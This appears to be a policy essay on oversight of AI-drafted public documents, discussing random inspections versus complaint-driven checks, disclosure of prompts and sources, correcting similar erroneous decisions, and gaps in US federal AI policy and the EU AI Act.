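A cluster of complaints is a good clue to where errors are. Suppose an office sent 600 letters to carers, 200 of which ignored the same exception, and three carers complain about it. An inspector who reads 30 of the 600 letters will find about ten errors, compared with one or two if she reads 30 letters from the whole caseload.

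The danger is that she will inspect only where people are good at complaining. Suppose the city has two districts, and a charity in the northern one helps tenants appeal.

| | North | South |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Adverse errors | 50 | 200 |
| Valid complaints | 16 | 4 |

If the office divides 400 inspections in proportion to valid complaints, it sends 320 to the north and 80 to the south, and finds about six adverse errors. With an even split, it would find ten. It would find almost 14 if it sent 320 to the south, but the complaints alone would give it no reason to do that.

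The office should therefore choose some of its inspections, perhaps half, at random. Only random inspections can show that the south has many errors and few complaints. The south then needs more inspectors, and probably a charity like the one in the north. Managers will be tempted to cut the random inspections when there is a known problem to investigate, since most of the files will turn out to be fine.

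### Making errors easier to notice

The simplest aid to readers is a line stating that AI drafted the document. Skerry (2026), in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a Public Citizen memo, proposes one for every rulemaking document that AI wrote in whole or in part. Such a line is easy to add and may prompt somebody to check the citations, but there is little evidence that it helps people find errors in their own cases. Kémy Adé's refusal letter carried one, but she would have noticed the error about robot panels without it. A label also becomes less informative as AI drafting spreads, since a tenant can't use it to tell which letter deserves a second look if every letter from the housing office has one.

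Knowing what the official asked the model to do would be more useful. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* lists questions that his organisation put to the federal personnel office, in a comment on a proposed rule, about the product, the prompts, the outputs, and how staff used and checked them. If a passengers' group could see that an official had asked for evidence in favour of fewer brake inspections, it would know exactly where to look. In the case of the humanities grants, DOGE staff had told ChatGPT to answer in fewer than 120 characters whether each grant was related to diversity programmes, according to Government Executive. The public learned this only because of a lawsuit.

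Ascher argues that US law already supports such requests. Agencies must disclose the critical factual material behind a proposed rule and explain the assumptions of any computer model they use. He concedes that these duties may not cover every use of AI, but thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that argues for disclosure. Agencies can object that staff will stop testing awkward ideas if strangers may read every prompt. This worry is reasonable for early brainstorming, but much less so for the prompts that produced the published text.

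The prompts may also no longer exist. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, according to *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). Prompts probably count as records if an official saves them in an agency system and circulates them or uses them for official business. Rough notes and preliminary drafts that nobody circulated generally don't count, and agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once the next version exists. Any rule requiring agencies to disclose prompts would therefore also have to require them to keep the prompts.

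Publishing the sources helps even a reader who has never heard of the AI. If each factual claim in a preamble links to the page that supports it, a commenter can check the claim in minutes. The lawyer in *Hennepin County* could test the health department's evidence because the department had cited seven articles by name. The Home Office's asylum summaries had no links to the interview transcripts. Adding links takes staff time, and some sources are confidential. Links also don't show readers what the agency left out.

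For individual decisions, the equivalent is a list of the facts and rules that the office applied. The tenant's letter would include "20 hours a week" or "30 hours a week", the savings limit, and each exception that the office had considered. She could then see that the office had not considered the carers' exception, or had wrongly decided that it didn't apply to her. If such lists raised the share of adverse errors that people notice from 40% to 80%, the office would correct 20 errors in the invented caseload instead of 10. However, a model could write a persuasive explanation after the decision that deters valid complaints. The office can reduce this risk by copying the facts directly from the case file and the exceptions from the regulations, and letting the model write only the sentences around them.

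The housing office could release its decisions with names removed, so that researchers could test for biases that no single letter reveals, such as worse outcomes for women or the southern district. Canada's parliamentary committee needed only approval rates to see that French-speaking African students were faring badly. Privacy is the main difficulty, since a neighbour may recognise a carer who has a disabled brother and a lodger even without her name. The office could publish totals for large groups and let vetted researchers use the full records on its premises. It would still need its own inspections, because researchers will study whatever interests them.

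### Making offices respond

A deadline can stop an office from ignoring a complaint, but only if missing it has a consequence. US freedom-of-information law generally gives agencies 20 working days to respond to a request, yet Student Defense had to sue the Education Department over its request about AI and public comments. In a benefits case, a tenant could keep her old rent support until the office answers. This would give the office a strong reason to hurry, but it would also reward people who file baseless complaints. An overworked clerk might also meet the deadline by rejecting every complaint, so the random inspections should include rejected complaints.

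When an office publishes the outcome of each complaint and the reason for it, later complainants can use that information. Robodebt's victims couldn't do this because the tribunal rulings against the scheme were private. Removing names from the rulings takes some work, but the larger problem is that an office may settle strong cases early to keep them out of the published record, so it should publish settlements too. An office that fears bad statistics may also become reluctant to admit mistakes, as the lenient reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals suggest.

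The most powerful measure is to make an office that loses one case correct all the similar ones. Suppose that 200 of the 500 errors in the invented caseload are letters that miss the carers' exception, and that just one of the ten successful complaints is about it. If the office corrects only that complainant's letter, it fixes 10 errors, or 2%. If it finds and corrects all 200, it fixes

9 + 200 = 209,

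or 42%. No other change to the complaint system comes close unless several happen together.

At $300 a family, correcting those letters would cost $60,000 a year, which the families were entitled to anyway. The more serious objection is that the first ruling may be wrong. More than 100 tribunal decisions accepted Robodebt's income averaging, and applying one of those to everybody would have been disastrous. A sensible rule would give the office a fixed time either to appeal publicly or to correct every similar case, which would also end the quiet settlements. The rule should be different for errors in the recipient's favour. Someone who was overpaid through no fault of her own has probably spent the money, so the office could correct her future payments without reclaiming what it overpaid.

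### What the law requires now

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) is the main US policy on federal agencies' own use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that AI used for decisions on federal benefits and access to public housing is high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before using them, and monitor them afterwards with periodic human review "where feasible". They must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI.

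This policy combines patrols and alarms, but it has large gaps. The required practices don't include telling people that AI was involved. The policy creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue to enforce it, and it doesn't bind a city's housing office. The list of presumed high-impact uses doesn't include writing regulations. An agency might also argue that a draft wasn't the principal basis for a decision because an official signed it, although under the policy AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

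Compliance has been uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for its 90 high-impact uses, while the State Department gave no information on appeals for either of its two high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department had reclassified some systems as not high-impact, which exempted them. The transport and health departments had neither updated their public inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions.

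Exemptions have since multiplied. In August the personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, although the budget office's list for that category includes hiring and pre-employment screening, according to Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," a civil-liberties lawyer told Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. But waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy. For high-impact AI, that policy requires a written risk assessment, yearly renewal and a public summary, so the officer may have less freedom than critics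 fear.

The EU's AI Act promises individuals more, but most of it has yet to take effect. Its transparency duties have been enforceable since 2 August 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). One requires labels on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, but the European Commission notes that it applies only to text without human review or editorial control. An official who signs a machine-written preamble will say that she reviewed it, so the duty does not cover most of the documents at issue here unless regulators ask how carefully officials read them.

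The Act also gives someone harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The high-risk fields include migration and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes. The right formally began in August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, so it is doubtful whether anybody can use it before then. The duty to tell people that such a system is involved in their case also starts in December 2027.

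The wait may be longer for systems that public authorities already use, which have until 2 August 2030 under the amended law on EUR-Lex unless their design changes significantly. Makers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after release, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. The amendments also combine both kinds of oversight in the Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems built by the same company as the underlying model. The office may investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint. If a national regulator asks it to look into a case, it must say within four months whether it will act.

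One US House bill would require agencies to disclose their use of AI in decisions and in dealing with the public, according to PubKGroup's *House Bill Would Require Agencies to Disclose use of AI*. Two others would mainly expand agencies' use of AI. H.R. 67 would add AI to the tools that agencies can use to assess mass comments, as Skerry notes. The other, whose introduction FedScoop (2026) reported, would have the budget office use AI each year to search for outdated rules and leave each agency to decide what to do about them.

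### Which mix suits which document?

For a single major rule, most of the inspection should happen before anyone signs it. For the brake rule, that means a citation checker and an independent estimate of crashes. The agency should publish the sources and the main prompts with the proposal so commenters can look for omissions. If the final preamble relies on important new evidence, commenters need a chance to check that too. The delay this causes is small for a rule that may last for decades.

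An office that makes thousands of individual decisions should permanently inspect a random sample of them, with extra inspections wherever complaints cluster. Each decision letter should list the facts and exceptions behind the decision, and when a complaint succeeds, the office should search for similar cases. An office that can make only one of these reforms should probably start with the search for similar cases, unless people hardly ever complain, in which case it should start with the random sample.

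The parties already read court orders closely, so a judge could give them two days to review the draft and ask only about citations and facts. In *Shahid*, this might have spared a woman an appeal over two fictitious cases. Some orders are too urgent for this review, and losing parties will try to use it to reargue the case. It also works poorly for people without lawyers, so the court should run a citation checker on every order and have a clerk read the cited cases when one side is unrepresented. Senior or retired judges could review a random sample to find out how often orders misdescribe real cases. Having judges do this would protect the courts from political pressure.

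Outsiders cannot complain about an internal memo they never see. Suppose a model drafts a memo advising the housing office's director to close the southern district's advice centre, and the memo misstates how many tenants use the centre. Tenants may protest about the closure without ever learning of the false number. Oversight of such memos therefore has to rely almost entirely on inspection. An inspector general or internal auditor could check a random sample of memos against their sources, but staff would need to keep the sources, prompts and drafts long enough, perhaps for a year. The closest substitute for a fire alarm is a colleague who knows the subject, so the director could send the memo to the centre's manager before deciding and protect anyone who reports a mistake.
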